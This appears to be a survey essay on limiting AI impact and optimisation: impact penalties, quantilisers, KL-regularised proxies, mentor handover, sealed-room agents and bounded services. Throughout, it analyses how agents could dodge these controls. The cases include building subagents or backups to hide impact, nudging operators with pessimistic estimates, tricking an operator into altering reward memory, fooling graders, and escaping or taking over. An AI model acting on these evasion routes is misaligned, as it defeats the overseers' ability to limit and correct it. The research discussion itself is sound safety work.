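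An agent that can modify itself might change the part that estimates its impact. If its program defines the penalty as the output of a particular component, the agent can alter that component. Armstrong and Levinstein considered the argument that an AI committed to low impact would preserve that commitment in its successors, but did not find it fully reassuring. Their penalty depends on the AI's own probability estimates, so even a change in how the AI processes its inputs could alter what the penalty means.

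### Acting through another agent

An agent can also build something that acts for it, so that its own actions make little difference. Stuart Armstrong designed a gridworld to show this problem in the post *Appendix* (2020). A robot stands in a very long corridor and is rewarded when a robot reaches a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the wall contain glowing squares, and a robot that touches one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

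The designers want to prevent this, so they add an attainable utility penalty with one auxiliary goal, standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. When the robot is k moves from the nearest glowing square, it can get γᵏ⁺¹ from this goal. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is 0.73 at two moves, where the robot starts, and 0.81 at one. If λ is high enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from a glowing square, and never becomes powerful.

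The penalty fails once the robot can build a second robot from parts lying nearby. While building, the first robot stays two moves from a glowing square and its best route to the red button remains the same, so it incurs no penalty. It then switches the second robot on and does nothing forever, which incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline. The second robot touches a glowing square and teleports to the blue button. The plan is worthwhile if building the robot takes three turns fewer than walking. If the penalty still depends on the first robot's abilities, the second robot can promise to take the first to the red button in exactly two turns whenever it asks. The first robot never asks, but the promise keeps its attainable utility constant.

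In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong found that the extent of the problem depends on the baseline and on what the penalty is meant to prevent.

| What the penalty limits | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the world itself | Fails | Holds |
| Losses in the agent's abilities | Fails | Holds |
| Gains in the agent's abilities | Fails | Mostly fails |

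The difference between gains and losses comes from control. If the agent can't give the second robot orders, that robot's power doesn't count as the agent's own, so the agent avoids the penalty for gains. But if the agent gives away its own legs, it is penalized for losing abilities unless the second robot remains obedient. To satisfy both limits, the agent needs a helper that obeys some orders and not others. Armstrong compared this to keeping very little cash while carrying a bank card. In his most extreme version, the original agent sits in a box inside the new one, which has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise.

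Armstrong pointed out that the result is a bigger problem for attainable utility than for relative reachability. Relative reachability is meant to keep options open, which a subagent does not undermine under the inaction baseline. Attainable utility is also meant to limit power, and a subagent mostly defeats that purpose. Turner and colleagues had added the penalty for gains largely so that the agent would not resist shutdown.

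Extending the penalty to everyone's abilities would cover the second robot, but it would also give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming better at their own goals. Penalizing only changes in the agent's own abilities would miss the second robot. To avoid both problems, the measure has to distinguish a tool the agent built from an independent person, and some cases fall between the two. Armstrong's example was a boulder that the agent sets rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have done instead, but a robot with a fixed program may have no more choice than the boulder.

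Turner disagreed that the problem required a theory of responsibility and pointed to evidence that simple measures worked in complex environments. But the SafeLife agents could not build other agents, so their success does not answer Armstrong's objection. In a reply under *Appendix*, someone, apparently Turner again, called the gap between an agent's measured power and its real power the main open challenge in impact measurement, and hoped that a better definition of power could close it without more information about human values.

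Turner had also proposed a check that penalises actions an agent would not take if it were simply maximising its goal. Building a helper that limits itself to keep a penalty low would fail the check as wasted effort. A critic replied that the helper might be slightly useful for the task, and building it could then pass. Turner acknowledged that how to apply the check to large, composite actions was an open question.

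### Two AIs and an asteroid

An agent can sometimes avoid the penalty without building another AI to help it. Suppose two AIs share a job, and each would do all of it if the other stopped. Each calculates that the result would be the same if it did nothing, so it concludes that its own impact is about 0. If the job is a catastrophic plan, neither incurs a penalty, although together they destroy a great deal.

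An AI could also create this situation by building a backup of itself during one job. The backup seems harmless at first, because the two together do what the original would have done alone. On the next job, each makes the other's impact look small.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggested making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. They described this as a patch for one problem, and warned that repeated patching ends when people run out of objections, which may happen before the design is safe.

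They also found a constructive use for the same effect. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people could deflect it with a laser if they knew where to aim. Saving the planet is an enormous impact, so a low-impact AI would refuse to give the coordinates. The designers instead use two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice cares only about cases in which Bob is off, and Bob only about cases in which Alice is off. Alice's task is to give the correct horizontal coordinate. If Bob is off, the laser will miss anyway because it has no vertical coordinate, so the right answer changes almost nothing and Alice gives it. Bob gives the vertical coordinate for the same reason, and the laser hits the asteroid. If each AI has a 0.1% chance of failing to start, both work 99.8% of the time.

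The low-impact rule still excludes other harm. For example, if Alice escaped and took over the world, the impact would be large even with Bob off.

A reader of Armstrong's early account extended the method to yes-or-no questions, which seem impossible to divide. Yes is coded as 1 and no as 0. Both AIs also solve an unimportant problem that people can't solve and whose answer is equally likely to be 1 or 0. The first AI outputs the answer to the unimportant problem. The second outputs 0 if that answer matches the answer to the real question, and 1 if it differs. Either output alone looks random, but together they reveal the real answer, which is yes if the outputs differ and no if they match. For example, if the real answer is 1 and the unimportant one is 0, the first AI outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

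This works only for AIs that send out information and can't observe each other. A robot that could see its partner would have to act as if the partner were off, and might behave bizarrely. Armstrong and Levinstein considered having each AI derive a general concept of low impact from the case where its partner is off, then apply it everywhere. But the concept "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" fits that case perfectly, and they found no easy way to exclude such concepts.

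### Strange ways to keep the number low

An agent that minimises an impact penalty may do so by producing an outcome nobody wants. Yudkowsky's examples include an AI that freezes all matter in place, and one that spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies close to how it would have been if the AI had done nothing. Krakovna gave a less exotic example on AXRP, where she said that an agent with an incentive to interfere might take control of its surroundings to keep them stable and to stop people from eliminating options.

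The inaction baseline discourages freezing the world, because a frozen world is close to the starting state but very far from one in which life continued. Spreading across galaxies is an extreme form of offsetting. An accurate measure would count the spacecraft and the materials they used, so the AI would get a smaller penalty by staying on Earth. A measure based only on a list of variables on Earth might leave out the spacecraft.

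Steering the operators is harder to rule out, because it may take only a small change. Suppose the next job is either to renovate a building, with an impact of 10, or to repaint a door, with an impact of 1, and both earn the same reward. At λ = 0.5, an agent that expects to be penalized for the next job's impact scores 4.5 higher if the operators choose the door. A slightly pessimistic estimate of the renovation's cost might persuade them.

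If the designers score each job separately, the agent gains nothing from influencing the next job, but it also has no reason to avoid building a backup during the first job that will hide its impact in the second. If the agent counts later impact, it has a reason to influence the operators, or to install a quiet weather-control system now so that its future actions disturb the weather less. Yudkowsky identified this dilemma but did not resolve it.

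He also described a proposed penalty with a denominator that could come very close to zero in some imaginable worlds. An agent with this penalty would spend all its effort on making those worlds slightly less likely. For example, a world with a probability of 10⁻¹² and a penalty of 10¹⁵ adds 1,000 to the expected penalty, far more than the utility of any task in the four-plan example. Capping the penalty would fix this. As long as λ times the cap exceeds the greatest possible utility, no plan certain to reach the cap can score higher than doing nothing.

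### Shah's three alternatives

In a discussion with Turner, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that any impact measure either depends on human values, fails to prevent some catastrophe, or stops the AI from doing anything useful.

An impact measure can easily make an agent useless. If utility lies between 0 and 1 and every action except doing nothing incurs a penalty of 2, the agent will always do nothing. A value-neutral measure would also miss some catastrophes. Shah imagined people who cared about machines not beating them at the board game Go. A program that won would be a disaster for them, even though it had only placed stones on a board.

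Turner doubted that this criticism was falsifiable, because one could make any event a catastrophe by inventing a preference against it. He asked for a scenario that actual people would consider terrible but that had a low objective impact, and said he had not yet seen one. He also said that nobody had named a goal that attainable utility preservation (AUP) could not pursue in some low-impact way.

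Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, responded by describing a gradual catastrophe. People want AI to help negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage new technology. He feared that increasingly powerful AI would make the world change faster and become more complicated, until people depended on AI for everything and could no longer choose their own future. He saw no sense in which this terrible outcome had a higher objective impact than the intended one. Turner replied that limiting each agent's impact would at least slow the process, and that low-impact systems that only answered questions might help people solve the remaining problems.

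Turner's challenge is a good one for cases where a single agent causes a sudden catastrophe, because even a crude impact measure should detect that. Such a measure may rank a slight shift in the Earth's orbit higher than the catastrophe, but that mistake makes the agent less useful rather than more dangerous.

Christiano's scenario is harder because the useful work itself has a large impact. If the best plan for reforming an institution and a plan that slowly removes people's control both have an impact of 40, the penalty can't distinguish between them at any λ. The penalty saturates again, this time because of the size of the task instead of the weather. The trilemma therefore seems stronger the more ambitious an agent's assignment is.

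It also leaves open how much information about human values a measure needs. Krakovna, who shared Shah's doubts about value-neutral measures, told AXRP that neutrality was not very important, since designers could put information about preferences into the description of the world or into the weights on different options. An objective with a separate low-impact term might also be easier for people to understand than one large learned reward. Shah worked on a method that infers preferences from the way people have already arranged a room, without asking them. Such information may be easy to obtain for a vase on a table, but for the reform of an institution it may be almost as hard to obtain as a full account of what people want.

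### Researchers' verdicts

Turner's opinion changed the most. In 2018 he hoped it would be easier to recognise actions that were a "big deal" than to specify exactly what people want. In April 2019, after a grant evaluator expressed doubts about impact measures, he listed reasons for pessimism that he had thought of in five minutes. One was that a penalty takes computing power and development time, so competitors would be tempted to leave it out. Another was that it would be most valuable in a world where people could build powerful AI but not align it, and there the first developer to weaken the penalty too far could cause the catastrophe everyone else had avoided.

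Turner kept working on impact measures, partly because he thought the work helped people think clearly about AI. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (Turner, 2022), he called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment" (AGI is AI with general abilities at or above the human level). He wished he had stopped working on impact measures much earlier, though he still admired the SafeLife result. A commenter on the post, apparently Krakovna, agreed that impact measures were not very useful for alignment except in clarifying ideas.

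Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that the main contribution of the research was conceptual, even if nobody ever used an impact penalty in a powerful AI. She said ideas such as interference are relevant to human autonomy, and a reward learned from people's feedback would face many of the same trade-offs. She thought the research could create a false sense of security if developers relied on a penalty that seemed to work and left out better safeguards.

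Evan Hubinger reached a similarly mixed verdict in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (Hubinger, 2019). Hubinger did not expect impact measures to help much with either outer alignment (giving an AI the right objective) or inner alignment (making sure the trained system pursues it). But Hubinger thought a better understanding of impact might help people check an AI by dividing it into a part that holds its objective and a part that searches for plans, then verifying that the second part is neutral between objectives.

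Yudkowsky listed many difficulties with low impact, but he thought the idea might have a simple core that nobody had found yet. A measure that could not govern an AI's behaviour might still be useful if it reliably showed the operators every large effect of a plan before they approved it. This use needs only a good ranking of effects, but a capable agent would still have a reason to look for plans whose effects the ranking missed.

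*Could there be “natural impact regularization” or “impact regularization by default”?* (tailcalled, 2023) suggests, more hopefully, that capable agents may tend to look for precise methods instead of forceful ones. An agent that solves a large problem in parts needs solutions that don't disturb the parts it has already solved, just as someone swapping two pieces of a Rubik's cube needs a method that doesn't scramble the rest. This is a reason to expect fewer accidental side effects, but only where they would get in the agent's own way. It gives the agent no reason to avoid breaking a vase that plays no part in its plan, and tailcalled accepted that there was no guarantee of safety. An agent with limited attention might also prefer a blunter method because it requires keeping track of less.

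Since 2023, both Turner and Krakovna have worked mainly on other problems. On LessWrong's topic page *Impact Regularization*, the latest identifiable post by Krakovna is from July 2020, and the latest by Turner is from December 2020. Krakovna now tests whether models scheme, or secretly pursue goals of their own. She has commented that the leading language models were "surprisingly non-consequentialist" for their level of ability, meaning that they seemed less directed at particular outcomes than she would have expected. The comment is undated but seems to be from around the end of 2023, so it is weak evidence about today's agents, which carry out much longer tasks.

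Turner wrote in October 2024 that AI had developed differently from how he had imagined. He now found the worry about vases rather quaint, since a robot built on a language model would hardly think that people wanted a clean floor even if it meant breaking vases. If it broke one, it had probably misjudged the effect of its own movement. He thought AUP might still help to train agents to check with people before doing anything drastic, or that simply asking the agents to check might be enough. However, an agent that understands what people want can still go beyond its task, as the unauthorised changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough* showed.

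## Limiting how hard the agent optimises

A capable agent may find a plan whose impact the measure underestimates. Designers could therefore weaken the agent's search instead of measuring impact, so that the agent no longer looks for the plan with the highest score. This changes the rule the agent uses to choose a plan, unlike a limit on time or money that a user sets for one job.

### Stopping at good enough

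*Satisficing* means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes the standard version, in which the agent tries actions until it finds one whose value is above an *aspiration level*, then keeps choosing that action.

In the four-plan example, where the utilities are 0, 5, 7 and 10, an aspiration level of 4 makes all three active plans good enough. The rule doesn't rank them, so the outcome depends on which plan the agent considers first. Raising the aspiration level makes things worse, because a level of 6 excludes the careful plan and a level of 8 leaves only the catastrophic one.

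A satisficer has less reason than a maximiser to go on forever. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes one that wants nine paperclips on average and is satisfied once it is 90% sure of having made ten. A maximiser whose utility stops rising at a certain number of paperclips would keep counting the ones it has, much as the broomstick kept fetching water. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that flattening the utility function does not stop an agent from maximising it, and suggests a utility that falls once the agent has received enough reward. If utility fell by one point for every point above 5, the fast plan would be worth 3 and the catastrophic plan 0. But this works only because the catastrophic plan overshoots. A plan that fills the cauldron to exactly the right level and also floods the workshop would still get the top score.

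*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) gives the agent target ranges for several quantities at once. For the broomstick, these could be the water in the cauldron and the water on the floor. The agent finds policies whose expected totals fall within the ranges and uses safety criteria to choose among them. Someone still has to think to include the water on the floor. A policy can also meet its targets in expectation but produce extreme outcomes, since an even chance of 0 or 180 litres averages 90.

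A satisficer might also build a maximiser, because an agent that does as well as possible will probably do well enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) mentions this objection and announces a proposal by Jessica Taylor that may avoid it.

### Sampling from a trusted policy

Taylor called the proposal *quantilisation*. It starts from a *base policy*, a way of acting that the designers trust, such as acting as a human probably would. The agent ranks the base policy's possible actions by expected utility and keeps the best fraction q, measured by the base policy's probabilities. It then picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to the same probabilities. The agent imitates the base policy at q = 1, and its choice approaches the best action the base policy could take as q approaches 0.

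Suppose people facing the four plans would choose the catastrophic one only once in a million times.

| Agent | Nothing | Careful | Fast | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.0001% |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.5 | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.0002% |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Maximiser | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The risk stays low because the quantiliser can make an action only so much more likely. Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser does. The actions in the best fraction have a total probability of q under the base policy, so the quantiliser divides each by q to make them add up to 1. It gives every other action a probability of 0, and an action on the boundary counts in part. Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and harm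 is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

The sum on the right is the base policy's expected harm, so the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. If the base policy's catastrophe rate is one in a million and q = 0.01, the quantiliser's catastrophe rate is at most one in 10,000 per decision. The bound holds even if nobody has measured the harm or thought of it beforehand.

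The same factor limits the benefits. If the base policy would find a cure for some disease once in a trillion attempts, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 would find it at most once in ten billion. The quantiliser is also unlikely to build a maximiser if the base policy almost never does.

Small risks add up over many decisions. At one in 10,000 per decision, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 independent decisions is about 63%, compared with about 1% for the base policy. Quantilising each decision increases the risk even more when a harm requires a series of steps. Suppose it requires ten particular steps, and the base policy takes each with a probability of 0.1. The base policy completes the series once in ten billion attempts. If each step ranks in the top tenth, an agent that quantilises every step with q = 0.1 completes the series every time. Quantilising whole plans avoids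 this, because the factor of 1/q applies only once. But if a plan contains 10,000 decisions, the base policy's risk is already about 1%, and at q = 0.01 the bound is about 100%, which guarantees nothing.

Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* adapts them to many-step decisions by treating unknown harm as a penalty missing from the reward function. This penalty covers the harm of a whole series of steps only if the state records the series.

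The bound also requires designers to know how much harm the base policy does, which may be hard to determine. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits an agent's true performance into an explicit reward and a hidden part that the designers left out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages −k in the demonstrations, a quantiliser's expected performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q. But if half of the demonstrations have a hidden value of +10 and half have −10, the average is 0 and the demonstrators seem harmless. If the explicit reward favours the bad half, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 then gets a hidden value of −10 every time. When the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

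Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line but earned reward for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to move forward but earned reward for leaning. In the third, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Quantilisers did better than maximisers in all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation only with the hopping robot at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse than imitation with the car and in pinball. Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied, and even there it did not strictly cover the trained quantilisers, because they only approximated the ideal one.

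### How much information a safe objective needs

Limiting optimisation would be unnecessary if designers could write an objective that was safe to maximise. For a very capable agent, the March 2026 paper by Marklund and colleagues puts a lower bound, in bits, on the information about people's preferences that this would take:

information ≥ (1/p) · [ t·log₂(t/v) + (1 − t)·log₂((1 − t)/(1 − v)) ]

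Here t is the threshold below which performance counts as catastrophic, on a scale where the best possible outcome is worth 1. The uninformed level, v, is roughly what a capable agent would achieve for people if it maximised a reward unrelated to their preferences. (More exactly, v is the expected value plus half the standard deviation.) The attainability, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The outcome used is the one with the highest average chance.

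Suppose t is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million. The expression in square brackets is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. Dividing by p gives about 2.3 million bits.

The bracket grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because that outcome will probably be unattainable, so the objective has to identify alternatives as well. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent needs about a million of them to expect one attainable outcome.

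The 2.3 million bits come to only about 290 kilobytes, the length of a short novel. The paper's claim that the amount is prohibitive depends on far more extreme values. In its example of a coding agent that runs an energy grid, an outcome is everything the agent will ever observe, which might take terabytes to describe, and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Attainability affects the bound most. If v falls from 0.01 to one in a million, the bracket rises only to about 9 bits, while dividing p by a thousand multiplies the whole bound by a thousand.

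The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the reward of one doesn't help the agent predict the reward of any other. This is plainly false of human preferences. Someone who knows that people don't want a blackout on Monday can guess that they don't want one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues therefore proved a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, different groups have independent rewards, and p is the chance that the agent can reach a group.

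Whether grouping lowers the bound depends on how attainability varies within a group. Suppose each outcome has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable and each group contains ten million outcomes. The agent can almost certainly reach at least one outcome in any group, so p is close to 1 and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. If instead the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable, p stays at one in a million and the bound does not change.

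Marklund and colleagues assumed the second case, reasoning that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, and concluded that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem. That conclusion seems too strong for their own example. The outcomes in which the grid keeps running differ in many details, such as what users will ask for next year, and an agent could surely reach some of them but not all. On the other hand, the second theorem assumes that the groups are known. Telling the agent which outcomes people regard as equivalent would require a lot of information about preferences, which the bound does not include.

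Maximising a proxy would be safe if the proxy were nearly right for every possible policy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a short proof that if the proxy is always within ε of the true value, the policy that maximises it has a true value at most 2ε below the best possible. But a small error on tested cases does not show that the error is small everywhere, because optimisation may lead the agent to policies unlike any that the designers tested.

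### Goldilocks' Law

The same paper by Marklund and colleagues contains a more encouraging theorem, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*: an agent with an imperfect objective can still be useful if it optimises neither too little nor too much. The agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

β · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ is the base policy, and β is the optimisation pressure. The *KL divergence* measures how far P differs from P₀. It is the average of log(P/P₀) over the agent's own choices, so it is large when the agent often does things that the base policy rarely does. A small β keeps the agent close to the base policy, and a very large β makes it a maximiser. Dividing the formula by β gives proxy reward minus a penalty of strength 1/β, so a high β corresponds to a low λ.

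*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses an example to show why a middle value of β can be best. A language model has three possible answers to a question, with base probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The third answer scores highest because it has a superficial feature that the proxy overrates. With the KL penalty, the probability of each answer is proportional to its base probability times e^(β × its proxy score).

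| β | Chance of the overrated answer | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, optimisation mostly shifts probability from the second answer to the first, which is a real improvement. Later it mostly shifts probability to the third. Above a β of about 121, the model does worse than with no optimisation. The proxy score keeps rising down the table, so a designer who could see only that column would have no reason to stop at 30.

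Goldilocks' Law has the same limitation. It states that for any positive amount of information, however small, there are a proxy with at most that much information about people's preferences and a value of β that together let the agent do better on average than the best policy chosen with no information. The law assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. It proves that a safe and useful setting exists, but it does not show designers how to find it or that the proxy they already have is one that works.

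To find the setting, designers would need to know how the proxy's error grows as the agent moves away from the base policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proves that a limit on distance also limits the error, if designers have a curve giving the largest possible error at each distance. The paper treats estimating this curve for a real evaluator as a separate empirical problem. Choosing λ poses a similar problem, because designers have to know roughly how large a catastrophe's measured impact would be.

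### When the base policy is an imitation

Quantilisation and the KL penalty both need a base policy that the designers can trust. In practice this is usually a model trained to imitate people, and even a good imitation can be unsafe to use as the base policy. Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain action, but the imitator, because of its uncertainty, assigns it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that always takes the action has an infinite KL divergence from the person, but a divergence of only ln(1,000), or about 6.9 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms), from the imitator.

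*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proved that this problem is severe for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and gives more weight to simpler ones. Each hypothesis has a slightly longer variant in which the person behaves the same way until some new event occurs, then pursues only the agent's reward. Past data fit both equally well, so the imitator can't rule out the variant. If the variant takes 20 extra bits to state, it keeps about a millionth of the original's weight, and an agent can follow it with a divergence of about 14 nats from the imitator. This divergence depends on how simple the event and the reward are, not on how much data the imitator has seen. With more data, fewer simple events are still new, but the safe limit on divergence rises extremely slowly.

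The researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model from 2023. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, the unmodified model played the student, and the agent received reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5. With a total budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back, so the agent kept collecting the neutral reward. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, the unmodified model gave continued silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably.

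With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can behave in a way that the base model would in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent after a student said something like "I didn't want to bother you." Another language model compared transcripts and rated the unmodified teacher above the 20-nat one 89% of the time. The experiment supports one part of the theory, that an agent needs only a small budget to push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show. It doesn't confirm that the imitator is especially susceptible to reward-maximising behaviour, since silence is simple for other reasons.

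They proposed replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. If three hypotheses put the chance of an action at 50%, 30% and 0%, the imitator uses 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, limiting the agent's divergence from this imitator also limits its divergence from the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

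### Handing over to a mentor

An agent could also decide for itself when a situation is unfamiliar enough to ask for help. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that evaluates its plans pessimistically and tends to defer to a *mentor* (a human or a policy known to be safe) when the mentor's approach looks better. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the idea and proves more about it.

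The agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1, but it believes a reward as low as −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose. Before each action, it calculates the expected value of its best plan, on a scale where a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. If that value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action. For example, if L is 999 and the agent sees a probability p that its best plan will leave it stuck at −999 forever, the plan's value is at most 1 − 1,000p, so a probability of 0.2% is enough for the mentor to take over.

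The risk rises in new situations because the agent considers every computable hypothesis about the world, including ones in which everything turns bad after some unprecedented event. The simpler the event, the more weight such hypotheses have. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the optimising part of the agent is never the first to trigger an event if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise the event, and C is a fixed constant. Each extra bit doubles the L required, and the bound on how often the agent needs a mentor for safety grows in proportion to L, so excluding a catastrophe that is harder to describe means accepting a higher bound.

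They also proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. The agent learns from the mentors by following one of them at random times, which become rarer. Under the schedule in the proof, this decline is slow. With a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would still choose about 70% of actions after a million steps and about 4% after a trillion.

These results assume that the agent gives some weight to the true description of its environment and that real rewards are never negative. The safety result also assumes that no mentor would trigger the catastrophe. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may hand over to a mentor just before doing something useful that no mentor has done. And it might build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor could be unable to stop. Armstrong's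 robots got around impact penalties in a similar way.

### An agent confined to one episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that optimises as hard as it can but has no reason to seek power in the outside world. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0. The agent cares only about reward in the current episode. A plan to gain power outside is useless to it because it will have received all of that reward before the plan could work.

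The agent has to believe this, however, and its experience can't show that it's true. The agent might suspect that its true reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds later, and so could try to trick the operator into having someone change that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the evidence as well as the correct one. The design therefore gives less weight to models of the world that use more memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room, which should take more memory.

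Cohen and colleagues made two main assumptions. The first is that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the policy of the human mentor who guides its exploration. The second is that any highly accurate model in which outside events affect current rewards needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the true setup. They proved that, as the memory penalty becomes more severe, the probability of the agent always planning with a harmless model from some episode onwards approaches 1. They also proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. To support the memory assumption, they noted that memory use among successful agents on a public leaderboard increased with the size of the environment, but this is weak evidence about a system that models the whole world.

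The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes this takes, and an ambitious agent might need only one to do harm. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, gives only informal reasons to expect good behaviour before then. Like the mentor-guided agent, this one needs far too much computation to run.

Even with a harmless model, the agent earns reward for convincing the operator, whether or not its answers are correct. Cohen and colleagues thought people could deal with this by trial and error, for instance by asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier answer. That seems reasonable for errors that people can notice and undo, but less so if they have already acted on a persuasive but flawed plan for a new drug or a power grid. The sealed room also rules out most of what people now want from agents,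 such as sending email or maintaining software, which requires the agent to affect the outside world while it works.

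## Limiting the task and the agent's authority

People can also limit the job they give an agent, even if it has to act in the outside world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a *genie*, an AI that carries out one command and waits for the next, from a *sovereign*, which pursues open-ended goals on its own initiative. Yudkowsky calls a genie a task-directed AI. Arbital defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible while working on a limited part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible is not a task, since one more paperclip is always better.

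A genie can ask its user questions before and during a job. Its designers may also find it easier to describe a safe way to do one job than to describe everything people value. However, its users get a new chance to misuse it with every order, while the people behind a sovereign are tempted to misuse it mainly during its development.

The definition also applies to the processes inside an AI. An AI with a well-bounded job might contain a component that tries to use memory as efficiently as possible, and that component's goal has no natural end. Yudkowsky noted that more resources and better reasoning help with almost any job, so designers would have to suppress the incentive to acquire them in many parts of the system. Withholding one particular skill is also hard, because an AI can often derive it from more general ones.

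### Small tasks that need great ability

A narrow task may still need a very capable agent. In Yudkowsky's *strawberry problem*, which Naiff and Goel use to introduce low-impact AI, an AI must place two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate and do nothing else. An AI that succeeded would be powerful, because copying a strawberry cell by cell is far beyond current technology; steerable, because people chose the task; and safe, because it did no harm along the way.

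Equipment that can assemble a strawberry from its cells could presumably assemble a dangerous microbe too, so giving the agent a narrow task does not limit the harm it could do if it went wrong.

Taken literally, "do nothing else" is impossible, since the AI needs materials and energy. A workable version would put the equipment in a room or a football stadium and require the AI to avoid large-scale effects on the rest of the world. Even then, an AI with good values might fail the test and an indifferent one might pass. About 1.8 people die every second, and an AI that cared about people and could build living tissue would have a reason to stop working on the strawberries and help. The test is useful for finding out whether people can hold a powerful AI to a limit, but the result is little evidence about the AI's values.

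### Broad ability from many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people could have AI with very broad abilities without building a single agent that pursues broad goals. People would instead use many services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. One service might translate text, another design aircraft parts and a third look for security flaws. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could become as general as any single agent. Drexler called this model *comprehensive AI services*.

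Translation is the main example. A translation system may need deep knowledge of psychology, history or geophysics, but its task ends with the translated text. If developers select systems for both quality and efficiency, any computation used for something else counts against a system. Drexler concluded that strong optimisation can therefore make a system more focused. This is consistent with the worry about the broomstick and its cauldron, because the broomstick searches for actions that change the world, while the translation system's developers search for a program that translates well with little computation. Drexler's argument fails, however, if an unwanted activity raises the system's score by more than the extra computation lowers it, for example because the system has found a way to fool the graders.

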